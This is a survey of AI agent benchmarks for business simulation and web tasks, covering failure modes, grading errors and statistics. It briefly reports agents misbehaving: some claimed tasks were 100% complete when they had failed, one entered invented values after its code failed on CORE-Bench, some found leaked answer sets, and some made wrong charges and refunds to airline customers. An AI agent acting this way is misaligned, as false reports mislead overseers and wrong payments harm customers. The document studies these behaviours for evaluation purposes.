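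Each of 16 models had three runs. One plot shows only each model's best run, which is the one that ended with the most cash or, if all three went bankrupt, the one that lasted longest. Four of these 16 runs ended in bankruptcy. A second plot shows all 48 runs, of which 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models avoided bankruptcy in every run.

The last column below is calculated from the published means, maximums and standard deviations.

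| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash, best run | Days survived in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 385, 500, 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | about 190, about 190, 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 134, 500, 500 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million | 500, 500, 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million | 267, 436, 500 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | None | 1, 147, 319 |

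GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost as good as Claude Fable 5 in the plot of best runs, but two of its three companies failed before day 200. Plotting only the best of three runs is likely to hide such failures, because a model that goes bankrupt half the time has an 87.5% chance of surviving at least one of three runs.

The best run shows what a model can achieve, which is useful to a developer trying to get that result more often. Someone who plans to use the agent once also needs to see the results of the other two runs.

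A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules ended with $15.8 million, more than even the best agent runs. Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, an advantage the agents didn't have.

### A company without customers

In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 attracted more customers early on than Claude Fable 5, then lost all of them around the middle of the simulation. The company survived on the cash it had already earned and finished with $2.4 million. That made Opus 4.8 the third most successful model by final cash, although its business had failed long before day 500.

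Chen and colleagues say the agent moved to "harvesting", or taking profit from the existing business without rebuilding it. That can be a sensible plan when only cash on day 500 counts, because customers have no value after the last day. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run fits this fairly well, since its customer numbers declined gradually to zero by day 420.

The losses at Opus 4.8's company look more abrupt. On day 231, the agent analysed one week of renewals and found that about 13,700 of 16,000 customers had cancelled. It may have accepted these losses to save money, or it may have been unable to stop them. A plot of customers over time shows the losses, and the agent's notes from the preceding weeks would help explain them.

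### When do companies fail?

A survival curve shows the share of runs still going at each point. It can also include runs that end for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose an evaluator starts five companies for 12 months. One goes bankrupt in month 3, a server crash ends the second in month 5, the third goes bankrupt in month 8, and two reach the end. Counting the crash as a bankruptcy would put survival at 40%, and counting it as a success would put it at 60%. The usual method, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses the crashed run only for as long as it lasted:

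survival after a bankruptcy = survival before it × (1 − bankruptcies / runs still going)

| Month | What happens | Runs going just before | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bankruptcy | 5 | 80% |
| 5 | Server crash | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | Bankruptcy | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 12 | End of simulation | 2 | 53% |

All of the CEO-Bench runs ended in bankruptcy or on day 500, so the curve is simply the share of companies left.

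| Day | Companies left | Share of all 48 | Failed in the previous 100 days, as a share of those left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 92% | 8% |
| 200 | 33 | 69% | 25% |
| 300 | 28 | 58% | 15% |
| 400 | 25 | 52% | 11% |
| 500 | 23 | 48% | 8% |

A single risk curve for all models would hide the late failures of the better ones. The overall risk of bankruptcy seems to peak between days 100 and 200 and then fall, but four weak models went bankrupt in all 12 of their runs, 11 times before day 200, so the later days mostly reflect stronger models. Among the other 12 models, four of the 13 bankruptcies came in the first 200 days and nine came later. This comparison is only a rough guide, because separating models by their results exaggerates the contrast.

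Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with. This suggests that the length of the run doesn't cause all of the agents' problems. However, 50 days may be too short for any company without customers to earn back what it spends finding them.

### Measuring the largest loss

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. The main score is the company's total assets at the end: its bank balance, its shopping-platform balance, and payments not yet released. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy and are included in the average.

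A separate measure records how much of its wealth a company lost along the way:

largest loss = greatest fall in total assets from an earlier high / highest total assets in the run

If a company's assets go from ¥100,000 to ¥200,000, down to ¥50,000 and back up to ¥150,000, the final score is ¥150,000 and the largest loss is 75%, from the fall between ¥200,000 and ¥50,000. Dividing the fall by the peak allows a fair comparison between large and small companies. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest fall in yuan of any model, mainly because it had the most assets to lose.

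| Model | Average final assets | Average largest loss | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 14% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 59% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | ¥47,000 | 58% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 98% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 ranked third by average assets even though two of its five companies went bankrupt. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million. Its average largest loss also combines the bankrupt companies with the survivors. If the bankrupt companies lost everything, the other three lost only about a third of their peak on average.

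Both of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies happened on day 17. A company fails after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance, so both companies had been overdrawn since about day 8. Revenue takes nine days to reach the platform account, and the agent then has to withdraw it. The agents had therefore spent too much in the first week, before any sales revenue was available. Reporting only the date of bankruptcy would place the failure more than a week too late.

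Across all runs, companies were overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, the platform account already held enough money to cover the shortfall, but the agent had not withdrawn it.

The largest loss can be misleading here because total assets exclude unsold stock. An agent that spends ¥60,000 on goods appears to have lost ¥60,000 until it sells them. The effect is small for a company that later grows to ten times its original size, but it could make a cautious company that never grows much look reckless.

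Fan and colleagues also tested the idea that agents collapse towards the end of the year and found that it "holds only in part". Growth slowed after the first quarter but was flat in the final weeks.

### Did dishonest clients cause the bankruptcies?

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent accepts contracts, assigns staff to them and incurs a penalty for each missed deadline. About a third of the clients are adversarial: they at least triple the work after the agent accepts the contract. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures, which it has to write down because it sees only the last 20 turns.

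The paper concludes that only three of 12 models grew their capital, but its results section lists five that made a profit on average. The three are those that averaged more than $1 million. They don't include Gemini 3 Flash, which nearly doubled its money to $394,000.

The abstract and conclusion also attribute 47% of bankruptcies to agents that failed to detect adversarial clients, but this figure may be a share of missed deadlines. He et al. sorted missed deadlines by cause, such as an adversarial client, unsuitable staff or too many contracts at once, but did not sort bankruptcies. The figure also doesn't match any whole number of the 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, since six would be 43% and seven would be 50%.

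A company can miss many deadlines without going bankrupt. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 adversarial contracts in a run and failed all of them, yet it survived all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt twice. He and colleagues examined 17 contracts that Sonnet failed and attributed 41% of the failures to assigning too few staff and only 12% to accepting repeated work from adversarial clients.

An evaluator could test the claim by adding back the money each bankrupt company lost to adversarial clients, including wages for the wasted work, and checking whether its balance would have stayed above zero. Replaying the run without those clients would be more convincing, because the agent would probably have used the time for other contracts.

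Agents could also fail after detecting a problem. An agent using Grok 4.20 wrote in its notes that it had one month of money left, then accepted a contract from a client whose previous contracts had all failed. Like the agents in PokeGym that knew they were stuck, it recognised the danger but did not act on it.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide | Example |
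|---|---|---|---|
| Final wealth in one run | What the company had when time ran out | Whether it was still doing business | Claude Opus 4.8 ended CEO-Bench with $2.4 million and no customers |
| Average final wealth | The typical return over many runs | Bankruptcies, if the other runs did well | GPT-5.5 came third in E-Commerce Bench with two bankruptcies |
| Worst run | How badly an observed run ended | How often that happens, and how soon the agent gave up | Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept $476 by selling nothing |
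| Survival time | When the company failed | Whether the survivors achieved anything | Kimi K2.6 survived every CEO-Bench run but kept at most 4% of its cash |
| Largest loss from a peak | How much the agent gave back | Whether it earned much to begin with | Claude Opus 4.8 lost less of its peak than GPT-5.6 Sol in E-Commerce Bench, but earned far less |

The measure that should come first depends on how the results will be used. An investor who can fund a hundred such companies might reasonably choose the agent with the highest average result, even if some of the companies go bankrupt, while the owner of a single shop would care more about survival and the largest loss.

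### How much can three or five runs show?

Three runs without a bankruptcy are weak evidence that an agent is safe. A model that goes bankrupt 63% of the time would still survive three runs in a row about once in 20 attempts, and one that goes bankrupt 45% of the time would survive five in a row about as often. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its five, but this difference could easily be luck. If two bankruptcies fell at random among the ten runs, both would be GPT-5.5's 22% of the time.

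The worst result also depends on the number of runs. A model with a 10% risk of bankruptcy per run has a 27% chance of at least one bankruptcy in three runs and a 41% chance in five. Comparing the worst of five runs with the single human run in Vending-Bench therefore favours the human, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge.

Repeated runs in the same simulated world don't show how much the results depend on that world. CEO-Bench used one random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random events, for all its runs, and E-Commerce Bench used one fixed world. This makes agents easier to compare, but a strategy that happens to suit one set of market conditions could succeed in every run and still fail under different conditions. YC-Bench used three seeds with one run on each, so it can't separate an agent's inconsistency from differences between the simulated worlds.

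An evaluator would need 29 runs with no bankruptcies to show with 95% confidence that an agent's risk of bankruptcy is below 10%. Based on the costs Andon Labs reports for Vending-Bench 2, those runs would cost about $3,000 for GPT-6 Sol and $23,500 for GPT-6 Astra.

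## Why do web agents fail, and when is the benchmark at fault?

Some of the failures that a web benchmark records are mistakes by the grader. A business simulator can calculate a company's cash exactly, but grading a web task requires someone to judge whether an answer in ordinary words is right, or whether a change to a website is the one the user wanted.

### How often is the official grade wrong?

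Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes by hand in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 WebArena tasks on replicas of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a software-development site and a map. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 once on every task in each of four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on similar tasks.

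The official grading program scored each run first. Reviewers then examined every failed run and changed the grade only if the website's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They did not accept the agent's own notes as proof.

| Setting | Official passes | Passes after review | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 of 116 |
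| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 of 116 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 of 122 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 of 114 |

The reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. Typically, the agent had given the right answer in an unexpected format or made a correct change that the grading rule missed.

These errors also distorted the comparison between step limits. Without guidance, official passes fell from 49 to 43 when the limit rose from 15 steps to 25. After review, passes fell only from 58 to 57, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the grading.

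All 47 corrections raised the score because the reviewers checked only failed runs. The official program may also have passed runs that should have failed. If 10% of the 51 official passes in the best setting were wrong, correcting them would cancel about five of the 12 successes that the reviewers added. The reviewed success rate of 38.2% may therefore be too high, and reviewing a random sample of passing runs would give an estimate of how much.

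### The failures that survived review

Gan and colleagues labelled each of the remaining 102 failures in the best setting by its first consequential error, which is the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing within its budget.

| Failure mode | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
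| Budget exhausted before reaching the necessary page | 13 | 12.7% |
| Answering before finding the evidence | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid command | 9 | 8.8% |
| Form or edit left incomplete | 8 | 7.8% |
| Repeating one action in the same state | 7 | 6.9% |
| Wrong value or item | 6 | 5.9% |
| Click that changed nothing | 4 | 3.9% |
| Repeating similar searches | 3 | 2.9% |
| Unsupported guess | 3 | 2.9% |
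| Moving back and forth between pages | 2 | 2.0% |
| Other | 2 | 2.0% |

The four kinds of repetition account for 44 runs, or 43%. The scrolling may have had an earlier cause, so detecting loops may not be the best place for a developer to start. An agent that opens the wrong page can scroll for a long time looking for something that isn't there. In that case, the first consequential error was choosing that page. The second category describes why a run stopped rather than how the agent failed. Reviewers sent doubtful cases to a second person, but Gan and colleagues don't report how often reviewers agreed on the labels.

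Some failures resemble the headphones order. One agent that was asked for a February sales report entered the right dates but stopped without running the report. Some agents also overestimated their progress, as in the terminal tasks. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was 100% complete.

### One run, several labels

Reading 102 runs by hand is manageable, but evaluators with thousands of runs often use ordered rules. Software checks the rules in order and labels each run according to the first one that matches.

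At Google DeepMind, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, used four categories in this order:

1. **Wrong termination:** the agent ended the run, and the benchmark judged the result incorrect.
2. **Stuck midway:** the agent repeated an action or a short sequence of actions.
3. **No reasonable attempt:** the agent reached the right page but never tried to finish, or it failed very early, for example by stopping at once.
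4. **Other:** anything else, including system errors.

A language model applying the rules agreed with human labels on 37 of 40 runs. However, an agent that stops immediately with a wrong result always matches the first rule, so the part of the third rule that covers this case can never apply if the software follows the order strictly.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used a priority rule in *BrowserForge*. They trained a small model to operate live websites from screenshots, then sorted 100 of its runs, each limited to 30 steps.

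| Outcome | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Ended the run properly or gave a final answer | 11% |
| Click loop | Clicked the same spot at least four times with no change | 29% |
| Back loop | Went back at least three times | 22% |
| Scrolling at the end | Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20% |
| Blocked access | Mentioned a refusal or a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep software out | 9% |
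| Step limit | Used all 30 steps without matching a pattern above | 8% |
| No action | Did nothing | 1% |

An invented run shows how much the order can matter. A user asks for the price of an adult ticket to a museum. The agent clicks "Tickets" four times without effect, tries other pages and goes back three times, then reaches a page that denies it access. It finally answers with an out-of-date price from a blog.

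| Scheme | Rule checked first | Label |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserForge | Final answer | Completed |
| BrowserForge | Repeated clicks | Click loop |
| BrowserForge | Going back | Back loop |
| BrowserForge | Access refused | Blocked access |
| DeepMind | Ended with a wrong result | Wrong termination |
| DeepMind | Repetition | Stuck midway |

All six labels describe something that happened. A developer who saw "click loop" might improve how the agent aims its clicks, while one who saw "blocked access" might conclude that the agent did nothing wrong.

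The order may also explain a discrepancy in BrowserForge's results. Tang and colleagues count only the 11% as successes, but an automatic judge passed 33.3% of the same agent's runs on the full set of 300 tasks. A random sample of 100 would almost never contain so few successes. Some runs labelled as loops may have succeeded, since an agent comparing products could easily go back three times. If so, the headline figure of 71% for runs with unproductive repetition is too high.

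Ordered rules can also make changes over time misleading. Wang and colleagues found that 42% to 49% of failures in several models without additional training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were "stuck midway" failures. They then trained a smaller model with rewards for reaching milestones. Its rate of getting stuck fell from about 33% to 21%, while wrong terminations rose to about 31%. They conclude that the training solved the planning problem.

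A run in which the agent loops for ten steps and then submits a wrong answer counts as a wrong termination, not as "stuck". Training that only taught the agent to submit something would therefore lower the "stuck" rate even if the agent looped just as often. The agent's success rate on WebArena-Lite did rise from 30.9% to 43.0%. Counting every run that contained a loop, whatever its final label, would show how much of that improvement came from less looping.

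Wang and colleagues also attribute some of the wrong terminations to the grader, the language model that judged success during training. It often accepted a run because the run ended on the right page, without checking the details of the answer.

### Answers that look complete

An agent can finish its run and give a well-formatted answer that is wrong. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) studied this with questions that require several facts from different pages, such as the submission deadlines for every track of a conference. The study trained a small web agent by reinforcement learning on three mixtures of human-checked and automatically generated questions, then tested it on 150 new questions.

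With up to 16 rounds of interaction, the agent gave a final answer to 50.7% of questions before training and 96.0% after training on mostly generated questions. The share of fully correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%.

The study defines three failure modes and gives a trigger for each. The last two columns show how often each mode occurs among runs without a fully correct answer. A run can have more than one failure mode.

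| Failure mode | Definition | Trigger | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least five similar searches in a row that find nothing new | The page words a fact differently from the question | 31% | 25–41% |
| Premature partial answer | An answer before half the rounds are used, with under 60% of the facts | A list of four or more items on different pages | 14% | 28–39% |
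| Failed synthesis | At least 80% of the facts found, but an answer with an F1 below 0.6 | A table with several rows | 7% | 18–22% |

The conference question produced a failed synthesis. The agent found different deadlines for different tracks, then entered 21 October 2001 for all eight.

Giving the agent 64,000 tokens of text to work with instead of 16,000 raised its score from 0.33 to 0.67 on one question that had caused a search loop, although it still repeated its searches. Across all questions, loops remained about as common as before. Failed synthesis became somewhat rarer in two of the three trained versions and stayed the same in the third.

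When the limit doubled from eight rounds to 16, premature answers rose from 7–10% of imperfect runs to 28–39%, at least partly because of how "premature" is defined. An answer counts as premature if it comes before half the limit, so answering after six rounds is premature under a limit of 16 but not under a limit of eight. Defining the term by a fixed number of rounds, or by which facts were still missing, would make the two settings comparable.

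The training reward may also have encouraged incomplete answers:

reward = correctness + 0.3 × valid format + 0.5 × productive tool use

A completely wrong answer could score 0.8 if the agent used its tools and formatted the answer properly. In another run, the agent found two of seven items in a list about Angry Birds cartoons and still received 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.8. The study suggests giving credit for tool use only when the answer is at least partly correct, and checking that an answer covers every item before the agent can stop. It didn't test either change.

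The paper reports that no search loops occurred on automatically generated questions, but its counts imply that at least one did. The agent trained on the balanced mixture had 43 imperfect runs with loops but only 42 imperfect runs on the human-checked questions.

The other problem is in the main example, a question about editorial roles at VLDB, a database research organisation. The study faults the agent for treating the VLDB Journal and PVLDB as different publications, which they are, and for discounting what it had found about PVLDB. Although the agent wasted rounds repeating its searches, it may have been right to reject that evidence. If so, the question or its reference answer needs correcting.

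### Short runs and unfinished work

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted websites. The sites imitate services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb, and each resets to its original state before every task. Agents had up to 50 steps.

| Harness and model | Success rate | Failures that reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 3.5% |
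| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 8.0% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 20.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 3.8% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 32.1% |
| Simple browser harness, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 69.2% |

The first five are coding agents, which can also run programs and edit files. Only 14.5% of their 633 failures reached the step limit, so more steps would probably not have prevented most of them. For eight models in the simple harness, Kerboua and colleagues report that 52.2% of 1,683 failures reached the limit. The published success rates imply at least 1,830 failures, so the 52.2% figure may come from an earlier set of results.

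In these examples, agents with similar scores failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly concluded that a page did not exist and so never published it. GPT-6.1 Sol created six files on its own machine but did not get all of them into the online storage the user had specified, and it said that one was missing. Kimi 3.1 Pro prepared a sales order but ran out of steps before saving it. These are single cases, so they don't show which failures are typical of each model.

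Kerboua and colleagues warn against treating a short run as proof that the agent stopped too early. Two Gemma models did stop too early on one task. They opened a page showing the requested date and status, then ended the run without reporting either. But a run of two or three steps can also be a quick, correct lookup, and some short failures by coding agents were requests for clarification or open refusals. A rule that labelled every failure under five steps "gave up" would group all of these with the Gemma runs, so the evaluator has to read the agent's last message.

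WebArena-Pro's grading method reduces the kind of error that Gan and colleagues found. Each task has a few written criteria, and the agent must meet them all. For most criteria, software first checks the website's data, then looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and finally queries an LLM judge. A criterion passes as soon as one check accepts it, and no later check can overturn the pass. An unusual but correct solution therefore has several chances to pass, but so does a wrong one.

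The judge's decisions matched people's on 89.5% of criteria, ranging from 83.1% to 96.9% depending on the agent. Tasks in that test had between two and three criteria each, and one wrong decision can change a task's grade. If the judge decided every criterion, it could misgrade well over 10% of tasks. This risk doesn't apply to exact answers, such as a name, because only the software check grades them.

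### Turning complaints into tests

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) started with feedback from users, whereas the failure categories so far come from researchers. Users submitted 109 tasks of their own, watched two agents attempt each one and voted for the better agent. They also marked individual steps as correct or incorrect and explained what was wrong.

Software grouped these comments by similarity of meaning, and a language model wrote a summary of each group. Two versions of this method produced very similar lists. Anupam and colleagues chose three recurring problems and created new tasks to provoke each one:

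- 220 tasks on a travel website that reliably showed their agents a captcha
- 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which displayed a privacy banner
- 100 trivia questions, to see whether agents would go straight to a web address they thought useful instead of searching first

Researchers can compare models by triggering a problem many times, but not from a handful of complaints. When it encountered captchas, o4-mini tried a wider range of ways to continue than the other four models, but it was also the judge that identified these attempts, including its own. The five models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, but the method would work with any agent.

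The third set of tasks did not often trigger the problem it was meant to test, because most agents searched first. A problem that users notice in a few runs may therefore be rare in general. Going straight to a known address is also often sensible.

DeepSeek R1, the only model that couldn't process screenshots, never noticed a privacy banner but marked more tasks as complete than any other model. Users had ranked it first of the five models in the original comparison. The results don't establish Anupam and colleagues' claim that R1 misled users, because R1 read the page's text, which a banner may not hide, and the researchers did not check whether its answers were right.

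### Deciding whose failure it is

Websites change, so a question that was once fair can become impossible to answer. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* reports a check of 3,099 older English-language questions against the live web. Only 20% still had both a valid answer and a working route to it. For 42%, the source was still valid but the recorded route was broken, and 39% failed the check. An AI agent did the checking, so some of those failures may have been the agent's own mistakes. People who reviewed new questions by hand found other faults, including wrong starting addresses and questions with no objective answer.

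Reference answers can also be wrong from the start. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated thousands of web tasks, each requiring evidence from at least two pages. People checked 100 of the reference answers against their source pages and confirmed 87%. Even a confirmed answer can become outdated. In one task, the agent must find the combined price of two pairs of football boots, and the reference answer of $240 will be wrong as soon as the shop changes either price.

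Wrong reference answers cause a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. Suppose 13% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and correct responses to those tasks are always marked as failures. These errors would cause 8% of the recorded failures for an agent that really solves 40% of the tasks, and more than half for an agent that solves 90%.

GTA also records a shortest route to each answer, which helps to locate an agent's error. If a failed agent never opened a page with necessary evidence, it had a navigation problem. If it opened every necessary page, it probably misread or wrongly combined what it found. An agent may also have found the same fact on a page outside the recorded route, so other routes should count too.

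The table suggests how to treat each kind of failure.

| Cause | Evidence for it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | A person can complete the task on the same site | As a failure |
| Blocked access | The site refuses the agent | Separately, unless the agent invents an answer or claims success, which is a failure |
| Changed site | A person can't complete the task any more either | Not at all, for any agent, until someone repairs the task |
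| Ambiguous task | Careful people interpret it differently | Accept every reasonable interpretation, and don't penalise a request for clarification |
| Wrong reference answer or overly strict check | The agent's result matches the evidence | Correct the answer or check, then regrade every agent's saved runs |
| Changes left by an earlier run | The site was not in its original state at the start | Reset the site and run the task again |

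The last cause may have affected at least one task in the WebArena-Lite audit.

Blocked access is the hardest case to classify. BrowserForge counts it as a failure, which is reasonable from the point of view of a user who didn't get the ticket price they needed. But whether a site blocks an agent can depend on the network the agent connects from, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same agent, and neither score would fairly measure its skill. Because access can vary by network, Tang and colleagues tested each website in their training data from their own machines.

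Evaluators have to apply the same rules to every agent in a comparison. Reviewing only GPT-5.5's failures raised its score by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the setting. A developer who reviewed only their own agent's failures could overtake a competitor without improving the agent.

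## How should failure counts be compared and published?

The same failure counts can support opposite conclusions, even when the grades and labels are correct. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and evaluators give each failed run one label.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 80 | 20 |
| Runs that failed by looping | 40 | 15 |
| Looping as a share of failures | 50% | 75% |
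| Looping as a share of all runs | 40% | 15% |

Model B loops less than half as often, but its other failures have fallen even further, from 40 to 5, so loops make up a larger share of its failures. Someone who saw only the shares of failures might conclude that it loops more. The share of failures helps a developer decide what to fix next in model B, but a user who wants to know how often the agent will get stuck needs the share of all runs. If evaluators publish the counts, readers can calculate both.

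The two models also failed different sets of tasks, and model B's 20 failures are probably on the hardest ones. If model A looped on 15 of those 20 tasks, the two models would fail in much the same way on hard tasks, and the shift from 50% to 75% would only mean that model B had solved the easier ones. Comparing labels on the tasks that both models failed would show whether this is the case.

### Early failures hide later ones

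Suppose an agent has to find a flight and then pay for it. In 100 runs, 40 fail to find a flight, 60 reach the payment page, and 30 of those fail there. Payment failures occur in 30% of all runs, but in 50% of the runs that reached the payment page.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings, of which 40 fail at the search and 30 fail at the payment page. If a developer fixes the search completely and changes nothing else, all 100 runs will reach the payment page. Payment failures will rise from 30 to about 50, although the agent is no worse at paying and now completes about 50 bookings instead of 30. This estimate assumes that the 40 additional runs are no harder than the others, which may be optimistic. Evaluators can help readers avoid mistaking the rise for a decline in the agent's ability by publishing how many runs reached each stage.

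### How much can 47 runs show?

Percentages based on a few dozen runs are imprecise. In the OdysseyArena puzzles, for example, 38 of the 47 failed runs that researchers read showed limited exploration, or 81%. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.81), n is the number of runs (47), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 67% to 90%. Limited exploration was clearly common, but the sample is too small to tell whether it affects two thirds of failures or nine tenths.

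A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare labels. For example, two of the 47 runs showed poor planning, and the simpler formula gives a range of −2% to 10%, even though a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 1% to 14%.

Both formulas assume the runs are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several failures come from the same puzzle. The interval also doesn't account for labelling mistakes.

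### Shares that add up to 445%

When evaluators allow several labels per run, the shares can add up to far more than 100%. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 office tasks that required changes to real calendars, notes, reminders and email. It reports how many of the failed runs had each of seven problems.

| Problem | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong change in an application | 95.4% |
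| Invalid format | 75.0% |
| Wrong choice between conflicting or misleading sources | 69.7% |
| Faulty verification | 59.2% |
| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Incomplete execution | 49.3% |
| Unwanted extra output | 44.1% |

The total is 445%, or about 4.5 problems per failed run. Some of these problems probably share a cause. In one run, GLM-5 read the input files and then timed out before producing anything. The missing calendar entries, information and checks could each get a separate label, although the timeout caused them all.

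The 95.4% also doesn't mean that nearly every failed run would pass if the changes to applications were fixed. Since 75% of failed runs had an invalid format, application changes were the only problem in at most 25%. More than 25% might still pass after the fix, because a run needed only a score above 60 out of 100.

Liang and colleagues don't state how many failed runs they analysed. Their pass rates imply 181 failures in 440 runs, but the seven percentages they report can't all come from whole-number counts out of 181. The only total up to 181 that fits all seven is 152. The analysis may therefore leave out some failures or define failure differently. Publishing the counts would have settled the question.

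### Matching budgets and harnesses

Comparing two models' failures also requires giving them the same budget. With half as many steps, the same model will run out of steps more often and have fewer chances to submit a wrong answer, so its mix of failures will change. If one agent had 50 steps and another had 100, an evaluator can compare them by counting only what the second had achieved by step 50. This is fair only if the agents didn't know their limits, because an agent that expects 100 steps may work less urgently.

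Changing the harness can even reverse a ranking of models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, research and customer service. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the better model depended on which of two browser harnesses was used. The models date from 2025 and now have much stronger successors.

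| Model | SeeAct harness | Browser-Use harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 40% |

On one leaderboard, GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42% and cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40% and cost $1,577. Neither difference can be attributed to the models alone, because the agent frameworks also differed. The leaderboard mostly ran each configuration only once because of the cost, so small gaps in scores may also be due to chance.

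Identical settings can still put some models at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues ran every model in one harness with reasoning switched off where possible, and they suspect that this held GPT-5.5 back. Their results apply to those settings, which a customer might not choose.

A provider can change a model without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that one had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. They also warn that when a provider refuses requests because it has received too many, some harnesses hide the error and the benchmark records a wrong answer. Evaluators therefore need to record the model's name, the provider, the date and any technical errors.

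### Shortcuts and harmful actions behind the scores

Kapoor and colleagues also searched the transcripts (the written records of the runs) for behaviour that the scores didn't capture. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model compares each transcript with a description of the behaviour.

In eight known cases on AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, an agent came across the expected answer. Some of these agents had found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets. In at least two of the three cases described, the agent carried on without using the answer, so finding it may not have raised the agent's score. Agents took clearer shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where they were supposed to rerun the code behind published research. One read a chart's label directly from the code, and another entered invented values after the code failed.

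They also found actions that would have harmed customers if the benchmark's airline had been real. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 instead of $100. Under a pass/fail score, these runs would count the same as runs in which the agent declined to help.

All the published examples of harmful actions come from a harness that Kapoor and colleagues later excluded. Its sample conversations included tasks from the test, which they discovered only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The examples still show that an agent's score may not reflect its harmful actions, but they are poor evidence of how often such actions occur.

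For three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones.

| Benchmark | Label | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Tool error | 90% | 84% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Tool error | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | Instruction broken | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |

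On SciCode, a run counted as successful if the agent completed at least one subtask. Tool errors were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, as were the repeated steps in IT-Bench. STAGE-Claw doesn't report shares for successful runs, so its 95.4% can't be compared in this way.

The gap between 56% and 2% on AssistantBench is less informative than it looks. A run there counts as having an obstacle only if the agent never submitted a final answer, so nearly every run counted must be a failure.

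People checked some of Docent's labels and confirmed 87% of 49 labels on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on the airline benchmark. They checked only one kind of label per benchmark and only runs that Docent had flagged, so the results don't show how many cases it missed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether correcting a labelled problem would have made the run succeed without replaying it.

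### What the checklists require

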